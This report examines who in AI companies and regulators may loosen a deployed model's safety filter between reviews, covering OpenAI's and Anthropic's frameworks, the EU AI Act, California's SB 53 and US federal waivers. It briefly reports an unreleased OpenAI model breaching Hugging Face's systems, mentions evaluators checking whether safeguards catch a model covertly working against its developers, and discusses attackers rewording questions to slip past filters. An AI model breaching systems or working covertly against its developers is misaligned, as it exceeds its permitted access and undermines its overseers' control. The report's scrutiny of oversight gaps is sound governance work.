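| Standard IT change | Staff following an approved procedure | Whether the task fits the procedure | Entry in the change log | Usually not at all |
| Normal IT change | The approver for that type of change, often with a board's advice | Assessment of risk and impact | Request, assessment and approval | Usually not at all |
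| FedRAMP adaptive change | The provider | Whether the change fits the class | Notice and supporting evidence | Within ten business days of completion |
| FedRAMP transformative change | The provider | Whether the change fits the class, then a security assessment | Plans, notices and assessment | At least 30 business days in advance |

### The day-20 request under the nuclear test

On day 20 the product manager wants to raise the assistant's filter threshold from 0.6 to 0.8. Under a version of the nuclear test, the outcome depends partly on what the reviewers wrote. If they made 0.6 a condition of their approval, it works like a technical specification, and her request goes directly back to them. If they only recorded that they had tested the assistant at 0.6, she can apply the eight criteria.

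The request isn't screened out, because the filter exists to prevent harm. A request to give blocked users a clearer message probably would be, as long as the message didn't tell attackers how to get around the filter.

The accident to consider under the first criterion is a user getting real help with injuring people. Suppose the filter missed 1% of dangerous questions in the review's tests, and the company adopts the nuclear industry's limit of a 10% increase. She then has to show that the new setting would miss no more than 1.1%. Raising the threshold lets through only the additional questions that score at least 0.6 but less than 0.8, so she needs to know what share of dangerous questions fall in that band. If she scored 3,000 dangerous questions and none fell there, she could be about 95% confident that the true share was below 0.1%, which would be just enough. If she scored only 300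 and none fell there, she could rule out only shares above about 1%, so the misses might still double.

Even the larger test would be useful only if its questions resembled those attackers will ask. Nuclear engineers can use physical laws and decades of records to estimate how often valves and pumps will fail. Attackers' questions are harder to predict because attackers can reword them as soon as they learn that the filter has changed.

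The third criterion requires her to look at what the newly admitted questions would produce. A classifier's score usually reflects how likely a message is to be dangerous and may be a poor guide to how much harm the answer could do. One question about making a nerve agent matters more than fifty about picking a lock. The fifth criterion probably doesn't apply to a new threshold, but it would apply if she also wanted to let the assistant send email, since it could then harm people who had never used it. The eighth would prevent her from replacing the review's test questions with an easier set.

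An exemption for verified pharmacists has a better chance of passing. Few dangerous questions come from real pharmacists, so the main thing to test is how easily someone else could pose as one. For example, if the company checks each licence number against a public register, an attacker could copy a real pharmacist's number, so the company would also need to confirm that the account belongs to the person on the register.

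The other team's plan to release the assistant to everyone fails the first criterion, because twenty times as many users would mean about twenty times as many accidents even if the filter worked as well as before. Each team has to start from the current record, so whichever team went second would have to take the first team's change into account.

The emergency provision would rarely justify loosening the filter, since frustrated customers are not a danger to the public. An exception would be a mass poisoning on day 40 in which the filter blocks doctors who ask about antidote doses. Any engineer on duty may switch the assistant off, but that wouldn't help the doctors. The head of safety could loosen the filter for those questions immediately and tell the review body within the hour.

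## AI companies' own rules on who decides

The largest AI companies explain in published safety frameworks how they test models for dangerous abilities, what safeguards they require and who decides on release. These frameworks are the closest thing the industry has to a nuclear plant's licensing rules, but the companies write them themselves and can change them.

A framework may govern three sizes of change. The company can change the framework itself, for instance by no longer testing for a certain kind of risk. It can change the safeguards of one model, for instance by adding a filter or giving some customers a version without one. An employee can change a single setting, as the product manager wants to do with the assistant's filter threshold. The published rules cover the first two in some detail but barely cover the third.

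### OpenAI's decision-makers

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the chief executive but has no veto. OpenAI says leadership can decide without the group, so the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. OpenAI says the short terms are meant to bring in fresh views, but they also give members who want another term some reason not to annoy leadership.

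The framework doesn't limit whom the chief executive may designate to decide in their place. The designee could be the head of safety for one launch or the head of product for a year, and OpenAI doesn't promise to publish the name. Because delegating can shift blame, as it did in the Zurich experiments, the company has reason to record each designation before anyone knows which decisions will be unpopular.

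The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* announced that it would become an independent board committee chaired by Zico Kolter. But directors can reverse only the decisions they hear about, and the framework promises the committee "visibility into processes" without listing which decisions leadership must bring to it. Directors will hear about the release of a new flagship model anyway, but probably not about a new filter threshold.

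OpenAI keeps a record of the reports the advisory group receives and of the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and recommendations, with some limits for sensitive information, and any employee can report a suspected violation. For major releases, the company publishes what it tested and why it decided to go ahead. If a model exceeds the Preparedness Framework's threshold for high-risk capabilities, OpenAI also describes the safeguards, though it may redact details. The framework does not commit OpenAI to telling the public when those safeguards later change.

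OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to give four outside evaluators access to some of the resources its researchers use, including source code and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect a model that was covertly working against its developers. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. The evaluators could notice if a safeguard got weaker, but ITPro doesn't mention them having any power to approve or block a change.

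### What sends a change back to review

The Preparedness Framework applies to a new or updated deployment if it could plausibly reach a capability threshold and no existing safeguards report covers the resulting risk. OpenAI sets two thresholds, High for models that significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm and Critical for models that create a new kind of threat. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework therefore does not cover a filter that stops someone from poisoning a relative.

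OpenAI gives four examples of deployments that need review: new frontier models, AI agents that substantially extend what the company's systems can do (even if only its own staff use them), incremental updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable, and significant changes in deployment conditions. The last matters most for safety settings. Making a filter much weaker could trigger a re-review, though the advisory group would decide doubtful cases.

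The company also promises to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working as expected. This can catch problems that no employee caused, such as attackers learning to word questions so that the filter misses them.

OpenAI already has most of what it would need to set written bounds on changes to safety settings. For each safeguard against severe harm, it chooses a measure of how well the safeguard works and a minimum result. Suppose a report requires a filter to catch at least 98% of dangerous biology questions. The filter catches 99% at a threshold of 0.6, and a product manager wants to raise the threshold to 0.8. She could argue that the report still applied if the filter caught 98.4% at the new threshold, but not if it caught 97%. OpenAI doesn't explain who may make this comparison, or whether a passing result would let her change the threshold without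 asking.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, adds more triggers. It covers smaller disasters, including single incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI must update its report on a model when it has reasonable grounds to think its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. The framework's examples are further training that materially changes the model's abilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident.

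OpenAI also checks every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last update, a more capable model is due in less than a month, or the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice. Under the first exception, a model with a much looser filter could pass the check without a new report, because loosening a filter changes what users can get out of the model but not what it can do. The duty to update a report when the safety case fails should still apply to a serious loosening, if someone notices the failure.

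Between full assessments, OpenAI may run what it calls lighter-touch evaluations, for example when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have changed. These help it decide whether to add safeguards or update the report. They are optional, and OpenAI doesn't name the person who orders them.

A more useful provision for mid-cycle changes requires OpenAI to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might fail. Reviewers could record, for example, that their approval assumes a threshold of 0.6 and release to 5% of users. An engineer who saw this record would know that changing either would remove part of the basis for the approval. However, the framework does not require OpenAI to show the record to the people who control the settings.

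### Changing the framework itself

The general counsel, the chief information security officer and the advisory group are among those who can propose changes to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. The legal department runs the process. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary responsible for compliance in the EU. Both receive the changes "for oversight", which may be weaker than a right to approve them first. OpenAI publishes a log with its reasons within 30 days of a change, so the public may not learn of it until a month after it takes effect. OpenAI also reassesses the whole framework at least once a year.

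Changes to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework follow the same route as release decisions, so the people who must obey the rules can change them unless the board steps in. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under the framework, because it thought society-wide measures and its own usage rules would address persuasion better. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi argued that the need for a response from society did not excuse the company from acting.

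A year later, the Frontier Governance Framework reintroduced a related risk, harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. If so, the initial review gives less protection, and it becomes more important to know who may reduce the monitoring.

OpenAI announced another rewrite of its Preparedness Framework on 18 August 2026. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company's models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds, and that much of the framework dated from 2023. One of OpenAI's unreleased models had also breached the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, although OpenAI said the new measures were not solely a response to that. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules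 post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company also paused some training.

OpenAI had apparently not released the new version of its Preparedness Framework by 18 November. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, said the company was still "working on a framework" for its newer training practices. In October OpenAI rewrote a different document, the Model Spec, its guidelines for how models should behave, CNA reported. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, from mid-November, still described the Preparedness Framework in terms that match the 2025 version.

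The delay matters because OpenAI said in that version that it had no models with Critical capabilities and expected to update the framework again before it had one, though it didn't promise to. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model, for cybersecurity, and linked to its April 2025 announcement for the rules. Although the post discusses the safeguards that such a model requires, OpenAI was making its most serious decision so far under rules it had already called out of date, and settling part of the standard in a blog post.

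### The Preparedness team

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report and later added OpenAI's denial. A spokesperson said the team still existed and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

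The two accounts largely agree on who does the work. Senior people in existing teams each look after one kind of risk, and Jain is responsible for all of them. Dylan Scandinaro, who ran Preparedness for about five months, now studies the implications of self-improving AI systems. The accounts differ on whether the people doing this work still form a team.

The changes to OpenAI's written rules did not transfer any decision-making power. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) gave the Preparedness team its own duties, including regular reports to the advisory group. The 2025 version assigns no duties to a team of that name and doesn't specify who compiles the reports the group relies on. The Frontier Governance Framework still lists a "Head of Preparedness" among those who may propose amendments, so OpenAI needs to either fill that role or remove it.

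The Next Web points out that a central team can become a place where staff file warnings that nobody acts on, and that specialists who sit with the engineers may understand the systems better. But two specialists working separately may each approve a change that looks safe only when considered alone. Suppose the biology lead exempts a group of researchers from a filter in the same week that the cybersecurity lead lets the model order supplies online. Jain may be the only person who could notice the combination, and she would have to hear about both changes.

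### Anthropic

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was in force from May 2025 to February 2026. It gave the final decision on whether a model's safeguards were good enough for release to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy. Before going ahead, they had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the Trust.

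The officer was also responsible for interpreting unclear parts of the policy and receiving reports of violations, which employees could make anonymously. The policy called for a way to take reports about the officer to a board member instead. In February 2026, Anthropic expanded its reporting channels and gave staff an informal way to ask whether something might be a violation. This could help an engineer who isn't sure whether a filter change breaks a rule and doesn't want to accuse a colleague.

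Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 in February 2026 and revised it three times by the end of May. The company now publishes Risk Reports, which estimate the combined risk from all its deployed models. Since version 3.2, the policy has let the Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report, required its consent to the reviewer, and given it regular briefings. Trustees can use these powers to challenge the company's assessment of its own models. Anthropic's public changelog lists no new power to stop a release.

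Version 3.3 refined how the company handles off-cycle updates, which revise its account of one model's risks between scheduled reports. This provision comes closest to covering mid-cycle changes, but it concerns the model's overall risk. A small filter change would presumably need an update only if it noticeably changed that risk.

Much can depend on a small revision, as in two entries in the log. In 2024 Anthropic found that it had replaced the test tasks its policy specified for measuring a model's autonomy, and that one reading of the policy would have required an amendment first. Anthropic considered the new test better, and may well have been right. Nuclear inspectors raised a similar point about the change of method at San Onofre.

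The other entry, from May 2025, narrowed the security standard for more dangerous models so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Until then, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. An insider with access to the company's systems might also be able to change a safety setting.

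Anthropic has written more about exemptions than about other settings. Version 2.2 required it to set criteria for giving trusted users a model with weaker safeguards, and to show that other controls, such as vetting and monitoring, gave equivalent assurance. The company's October 2024 plan for vetting partners, which it called non-binding, doesn't mention who approves an exemption or when it expires. An expiry date would force someone to review the exemption, and might have shortened the 11-month gap in Anthropic's biology filtering.

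### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other large American developers published shorter rules in 2025: Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework, Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. California has required large developers to publish such documents since January 2026, so newer editions may assign these roles differently.

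| Company (2025 edition) | Who assesses the risk | Who approves release | Who may change one setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Staff who prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough | A corporate governance body | Not stated |
| Meta | Research and product teams, then reviewers from several disciplines | A leadership team | Not stated |
| Microsoft | Staff who evaluate the model and document the results | The executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Not stated |
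| xAI | Risk owners for areas such as weapons and cyberattacks | Not stated | Not stated |

Microsoft places its framework under internal audit and board oversight, and its Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes to it. Google DeepMind aims to tell governments if a model poses an unresolved material risk to public safety. xAI would notify law enforcement of an imminent catastrophe and, if necessary, temporarily shut the system down. xAI also plans to name a risk owner for each area. This comes close to the idea of an accountable owner, although someone who owns a risk such as cyberattacks may not control every setting that affects it.

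### Who may change a single setting

The product manager cannot tell from these rules whether she may raise the threshold. OpenAI does not name anyone below the chief executive's designate who may loosen a safety setting, or limit how far that person may go. Anthropic's version 2.2 and the other four companies' 2025 editions did neither.

A few provisions come close to covering who may change safety settings between reviews. OpenAI requires approval before changes to its systems and applications in general go live, which probably includes changes to a filter threshold. But this rule appears in a list of security controls, and OpenAI doesn't specify who gives the approval. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that the list is mostly principles, which outsiders find hard to evaluate, and calls for outside audits with published results.

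OpenAI also has response teams that investigate safety incidents and act to contain them. These teams presumably have authority to tighten settings quickly, but the plan that defines that authority is internal. In its 2024 plans, Anthropic assigned its security team to review infrastructure changes and human reviewers to judge difficult cases during a jailbreak. Those plans cover attacks on the system but don't cover who may loosen a filter when customers complain.

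xAI published a figure that could serve as a bound. It would deploy a system only if the system answered fewer than one in 20 of the restricted questions in its tests. A manager at xAI could in principle loosen a filter as long as the result stayed under 5%. That is a clear limit, but a generous one. If a model answered 1% of such questions at its formal review, a series of small changes could raise that almost fivefold without breaking the rule.

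Companies may have good reasons to keep such rules private. Attackers would like to know the exact threshold and the name of the person who can raise it, and internal rules change more often than a public document can. Companies could still publish the job title of the person who may loosen a type of filter, the evidence that person needs, and how often such filters were loosened last year. None of this would help anyone get past the filter. Without it, an outsider can't distinguish a company with careful internal rules from one where any engineer with a password can change the threshold.

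### When a rival releases a dangerous model

Several companies reserve the right to weaken their safeguards if a competitor acts less safely. OpenAI's clause applies when another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then lower its own requirements if it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly announces the change, and stays more protective than the other developer. It must also share information to support its claim that it is more protective.

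OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the revision overall as bringing stronger requirements and clearer guidance. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were divided over the new framework, and that some praised OpenAI for publishing it at all. Fortune also reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model that posed more than a medium risk.

The companies argue that a filter protects the public less if attackers can go elsewhere. Suppose a strict filter would stop 100 attackers a year. A rival then releases an equally capable model with no filter, and 90 of the 100 switch to it. The filter now stops only 10 attackers, but it blocks as many pharmacists as before. The company also loses customers to the rival, which might leave it with less money and influence to devote to safety.

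One problem with this argument is that small increases in risk add up. If five companies respond to the rival in turn, and each raises the overall risk by 3%, the total rises by about 16%. Each could truthfully report that it added little, because it measured from a level that already included the earlier increases. Requiring each company to stay more protective than the rival doesn't prevent this, because if the rival has no safeguards, even a weak filter meets the requirement.

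OpenAI's clause also contains no duty to restore the safeguards later. If a government forced the rival to add a filter, the 90 attackers might come back to OpenAI because its safeguards were now easier to get past. The company also decides for itself whether its conditions are met, while it is losing business. The public announcement is the strongest protection, since it lets critics check the reasoning.

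However, rivals can affect OpenAI's decisions without any announcement. Whenever the advisory group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the existing risk from other companies' models. It could therefore accept a weaker filter in an ordinary review, and OpenAI might never need to invoke the clause.

A footnote in Anthropic's version 2.2 similarly said that if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without adequate safeguards, the company might lower its own, because its share of the added risk would be small. It would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate. Version 3.0 went further. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over competitors. In April, Anthropic added that it could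 still pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

Google DeepMind and Meta both take other companies into account in their rules. Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta counted a catastrophic risk only if its model would "uniquely enable" the threat, so a risk could stop counting once another company's model offered the same help. Neither provision lets a product manager loosen a filter because a competitor's chatbot answers more questions, but she could still make that argument informally. A company should decide in advance whether the head of safety may accept it.

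### Independent grades

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), an independent study, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would reach only 52%. Almost no company had set a numerical limit on the risk it would accept.

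Some of the governance criteria are relevant to delegation, such as whether each major risk has an owner and whether the company has rules for deciding on release. A company could satisfy both and still not define who has authority over thresholds. The scores also measure what companies wrote rather than what they do, so a company with strict practices but a vague document would score lower than one that ignored a well-written document.

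The AI Safety Index assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, collects the evidence and asks a panel of experts to grade it. The December 2025 edition graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including governance and accountability. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five some form of D. The grades depend on the panel's judgement, and an overall C+ can hide large differences between areas. Both assessments came out before Anthropic's version 3.0 and OpenAI's changes to its Preparedness work, so neither reflects who holds authority at those companies now.

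## Laws and government rules on changing a deployed AI system

European and Californian laws specify when a company must reassess a model it has changed, what it must publish, and whether it must notify a public authority, but they do not determine which employee may loosen a chatbot's filter. US federal agencies follow separate rules for the AI systems they use. In 2026, the US Defense Department fought one of its suppliers in court over who may limit the uses of a model.

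### Europe's code for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has one set of rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and another for systems with particular high-risk uses. Companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe must assess and reduce systemic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way to do this.

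The code is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, so a company can show in other ways that it complies with the Act. A company that signs must write a Model Report for the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, before releasing a model. In it, the company explains why it considers the systemic risks acceptable and names foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail. It also describes its safeguards and includes the system prompt, which gives the AI Office a baseline if it later examines the running model.

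Signatories must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for accepting the risks. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, they must finish a full new risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. They must then give the AI Office access to the report within five business days of approving it. A signatory acting in good faith may take up to 15 business days if it supplies an interim report without delay.

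It is less clear whether this rule covers a looser filter. The rule concerns changes to a model, and a filter is a separate program. Neither the code's examples of grounds for an update nor those in OpenAI's framework include weaker safeguards. A company whose safeguards become materially less effective must reassess its general safety framework, which is a separate document. But signatories agree to interpret the code in light of its purpose, which is to reduce systemic risk, and a company that relied on a filter in its report can't easily argue that the filter has no bearing on that risk. Reviewers can settle the question in advance by listing a higher filter threshold as one of the conditions that would undermine their reasoning.

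Between full assessments, signatories run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points that they themselves choose and justify. A trigger point might be a date, an amount of training computation, a new tool or an increase in the number of people with access. If the results are worrying, the company can test more thoroughly or start a full assessment. For the assistant on day 20, the company might have set trigger points at 5%, 25% and 100% of users. The team that wanted to release it to everyone would then have to run the tests at each step.

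The code also divides responsibility within the company. Samwald and colleagues describe one way for a company to meet this part of the code. In their scheme, a board committee oversees risk management. The executives who run research or products own the risks from models, and they assign parts of that responsibility to the managers below them. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them and must not run research or products. Auditors check the whole arrangement and report to the board.

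Under this arrangement, the head of product would own the risk from the assistant's filter, the product manager would own a share of it, and the head of safety would monitor them both. This prevents the head of product from treating safety as another department's job, but it also leaves the risk with someone who gains from growth. The code doesn't let the head of safety veto a looser threshold, so a company that wants such a veto has to write it into its own rules.

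The AI Office sees Model Reports in full, except where national security law requires redactions. The public gets at most a summary, which companies must publish only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Signatories also keep up-to-date descriptions of their safeguards and records of key decisions, which the AI Office can request.

### When a changed system counts as a new one

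The Act has a more formal trigger for re-reviewing high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or forms part of a medical device. The provider, normally the company that puts the system on the market, must first carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Article 43(4), as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if the modified system stays with its current user.

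Under Article 3(23) of the AI Act, a modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment, and it either affects the system's compliance or changes the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, lists reconfigured filters and altered safety thresholds among the changes that might affect compliance. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on which modifications count as substantial.

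Older EU product rules give some idea of the likely answer. According to CERRE's summary, a change is substantial if it goes beyond what the first risk assessment covered, introduces a new danger or worsens an existing one, and the product needs extra protection as a result. Tightening a filter would rarely meet that test, but loosening one might. The provider would not have to retest parts of the system that the change did not affect.

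A provider can avoid reassessment by assessing planned changes in advance. Suppose a recruitment tool scores applicants from 0 to 100 and shortlists those above 70. If the provider's initial assessment covers every cut-off from 60 to 80, an employer can choose 65 without a new assessment, but a cut-off of 50 would need one. This works much like the plans that the FDA approves for medical devices, and it gives the provider a reason to assess a wide range at the start. The European Commission's *Recital 128* applies the same idea to systems that keep learning after release, as long as the provider planned and assessed the changes in advance.

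Planned changes to one AI system can still cause problems in another. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses those ratings to decide how readily to raise an alarm after the operation. The first system's provider updates it under a plan that the system's assessment covered, and the ratings become more accurate for elderly patients. But the alarm system's provider tested it with the old ratings, so it may now miss patients who are getting worse. Nobody has substantially modified either system, so no rule requires a new review of the two together.

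### How a customer can become the provider

Unlike a military commander, who keeps responsibility for what they delegate, a technology vendor can lose much of its legal responsibility when a customer changes the product. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a customer or other outsider becomes the provider if they rebrand or substantially modify a high-risk system, or change another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk.

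In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer buys a tool for ranking job applicants. Its HR department changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's settings page. These changes may alter the risks even though the code stays the same. If this counted as a substantial modification, the retailer would take on the provider's duties, possibly without anyone in HR realising it.

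The vendor would then stop being the provider of that system, but it would have to help the retailer comply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) specifies that this help includes technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. The maker of an ordinary chatbot can avoid these duties by clearly stating that customers may not turn it into a high-risk system. That seems fair to a vendor that cannot supervise its customers, but less fair if the vendor designed a setting that encourages customers to make the change.

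Under the Commission's test, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation (Orrick, *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs*, 2025). If the modifier of a highly capable model can't find out the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations (Slaughter and May). Raising a filter threshold involves no training, so it can't make someone a provider under this test, however much harm it allows.

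### What the 2026 Omnibus postponed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the law postponed most duties for high-risk systems because the technical standards and guidelines weren't ready. The dates below follow the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*.

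| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Duties of companies that provide general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Fines for breaking those duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on certain systems that can produce sexual images without consent | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for uses such as recruitment and education, including Article 25 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

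The Omnibus did not postpone Article 43(4), but a provider has little to reassess until the requirements for high-risk systems apply. Most high-risk systems already on the market by then will not have to meet them unless their providers significantly change the design afterwards. A company therefore has a reason to release a system before the deadline and then avoid significant design changes, even ones that would make it safer. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

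Whether the new ban applies to an AI system depends directly on its safety settings. The ban covers systems that lack reasonable and adequate safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The EU's examples of safeguards include filters, refusal training and limits on use. An employee who weakens an image filter could therefore turn a lawful product into a prohibited one. Adequate safeguards must also correct misuse that people observe or report, so a company that loosened a filter after putting its system on the market would find it hard to argue that the ban applies only to putting it on the market.

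### California, New York and Illinois

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the law mainly requires certain developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework, publish a report before making a new model available, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency office, and report critical safety incidents. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch" because it relies on transparency and doesn't require the state to approve models.

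The law requires large developers to update their frameworks annually (ZwillGen, 2025). If they make a material change to a framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer must also publish a new transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of a model. The legislature left it to large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial, so a company could decide that retraining counts but loosening a filter doesn't.

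California's *SB 53* requires a large developer to publish and implement a framework, and forbids materially false statements about compliance. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. This gives a company's promises some legal force, but also a reason to promise little. A product manager can break the law by moving a threshold if the framework commits to catching 98% of dangerous biology questions, but almost certainly can't if it commits only to "appropriate safeguards".

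New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's approach. It focuses on disclosure, though an earlier version would have barred companies from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. They still decide who has authority over safety settings.

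Illinois SB 315 provides for audits, which could fill a gap in the disclosure rules by checking what happened between reviews. To do this, an auditor would need the log of changes to settings and the freedom to choose which entries to examine, since the framework shows only what the company intended.

### Who outside the company would learn of the day-20 change

Suppose the company built the assistant's model itself, has signed the European code and is large enough for California's law to apply. The company lets the product manager raise the filter threshold from 0.6 to 0.8.

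In Europe, an ordinary chatbot isn't a high-risk system, so the outcome depends on the code. The code concerns systemic risk, so the two groups of users she wants to help raise different issues. Answers about maximum doses might help someone poison a few people, which is terrible but probably not systemic, while answers about software flaws might contribute to a large cyberattack, which the code covers. If the company decides that the looser filter undermines its case on cyberattacks, it must finish a new assessment before making the change. If it decides otherwise, it need not notify anyone.

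The AI Office could learn of the change later from a routine six-monthly update. But the code contains the exceptions that OpenAI's framework repeats, so a company can probably skip the update if only the filter has changed.

In California, the company would have to publish a report only if its own framework treated the new threshold as a substantial modification. After the change, it could say nothing about the filter, but it could not lawfully claim that the filter still worked as tested if that claim was materially misleading about catastrophic risk.

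| What happens | Does the EU's AI Office learn of it? | Does California learn of it? |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold rises, and the company considers this immaterial | Not when it happens | No |
| The threshold rises, and the company considers this material | Yes, from an updated report | Only if the company's framework counts it as a substantial modification |
| The assistant's help leads to one serious injury | Yes, within 15 days of the company's learning of the model's role | Usually not |
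| The assistant's help with a biological weapon kills more than 50 people | Yes, within 10 days of the company's learning of the model's role | Yes, normally within 15 days of discovery |

The reports a company sends the AI Office after an injury could be quite informative. Under the code, the company investigates the root cause, including any failure of its safeguards, so it should mention the higher threshold if that contributed to the injury. But it can report only what it knows about, and a poisoning victim may not know that the poisoner consulted a chatbot.

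The Omnibus also strengthened the AI Office's power to inspect companies and order them to keep documents. For certain systems whose provider also makes the underlying model, the office could demand the assistant's change log. It would first need a reason to investigate, and the most likely one may be a complaint from an employee.

### Waivers inside the federal government

The US government has more explicit rules for waiving safeguards on AI it uses itself. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21. The memorandum requires agencies to follow minimum practices for high-impact AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it and maintain human oversight.

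An agency's chief AI officer may waive one or more of these practices for a particular system. The officer must determine in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can revoke a waiver at any time. The agency tracks its waivers centrally and reports them to the budget office.

If a benefits agency wanted to skip testing before using a new fraud detector, one named official would have to sign for the exemption and give reasons that someone outside the agency could read. None of the AI companies' published rules is as clear about who may grant an exemption. But the phrase "unacceptably impede" is vague, and the official's other duties include promoting the use of AI. An official judged by how many systems the agency adopts may interpret the phrase broadly and grant many exemptions.

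The memorandum doesn't cover national security systems. The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, covers autonomous weapons. Most of these weapons need approval from a group of senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, before formal development and again before troops receive them.

A weapon needs a new senior review if it differs substantially from what the officials approved. Relevant differences include changes in its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or possible enemy countermeasures. An AI company could adapt that list to decide when its own systems need another review, replacing enemy countermeasures with new ways around a filter. The deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but a legal review is still required, so even an urgent case gets some independent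 scrutiny.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Defense Department and Anthropic disagreed about who should set the limits on a model the military uses. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", including the most sensitive military and intelligence work. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

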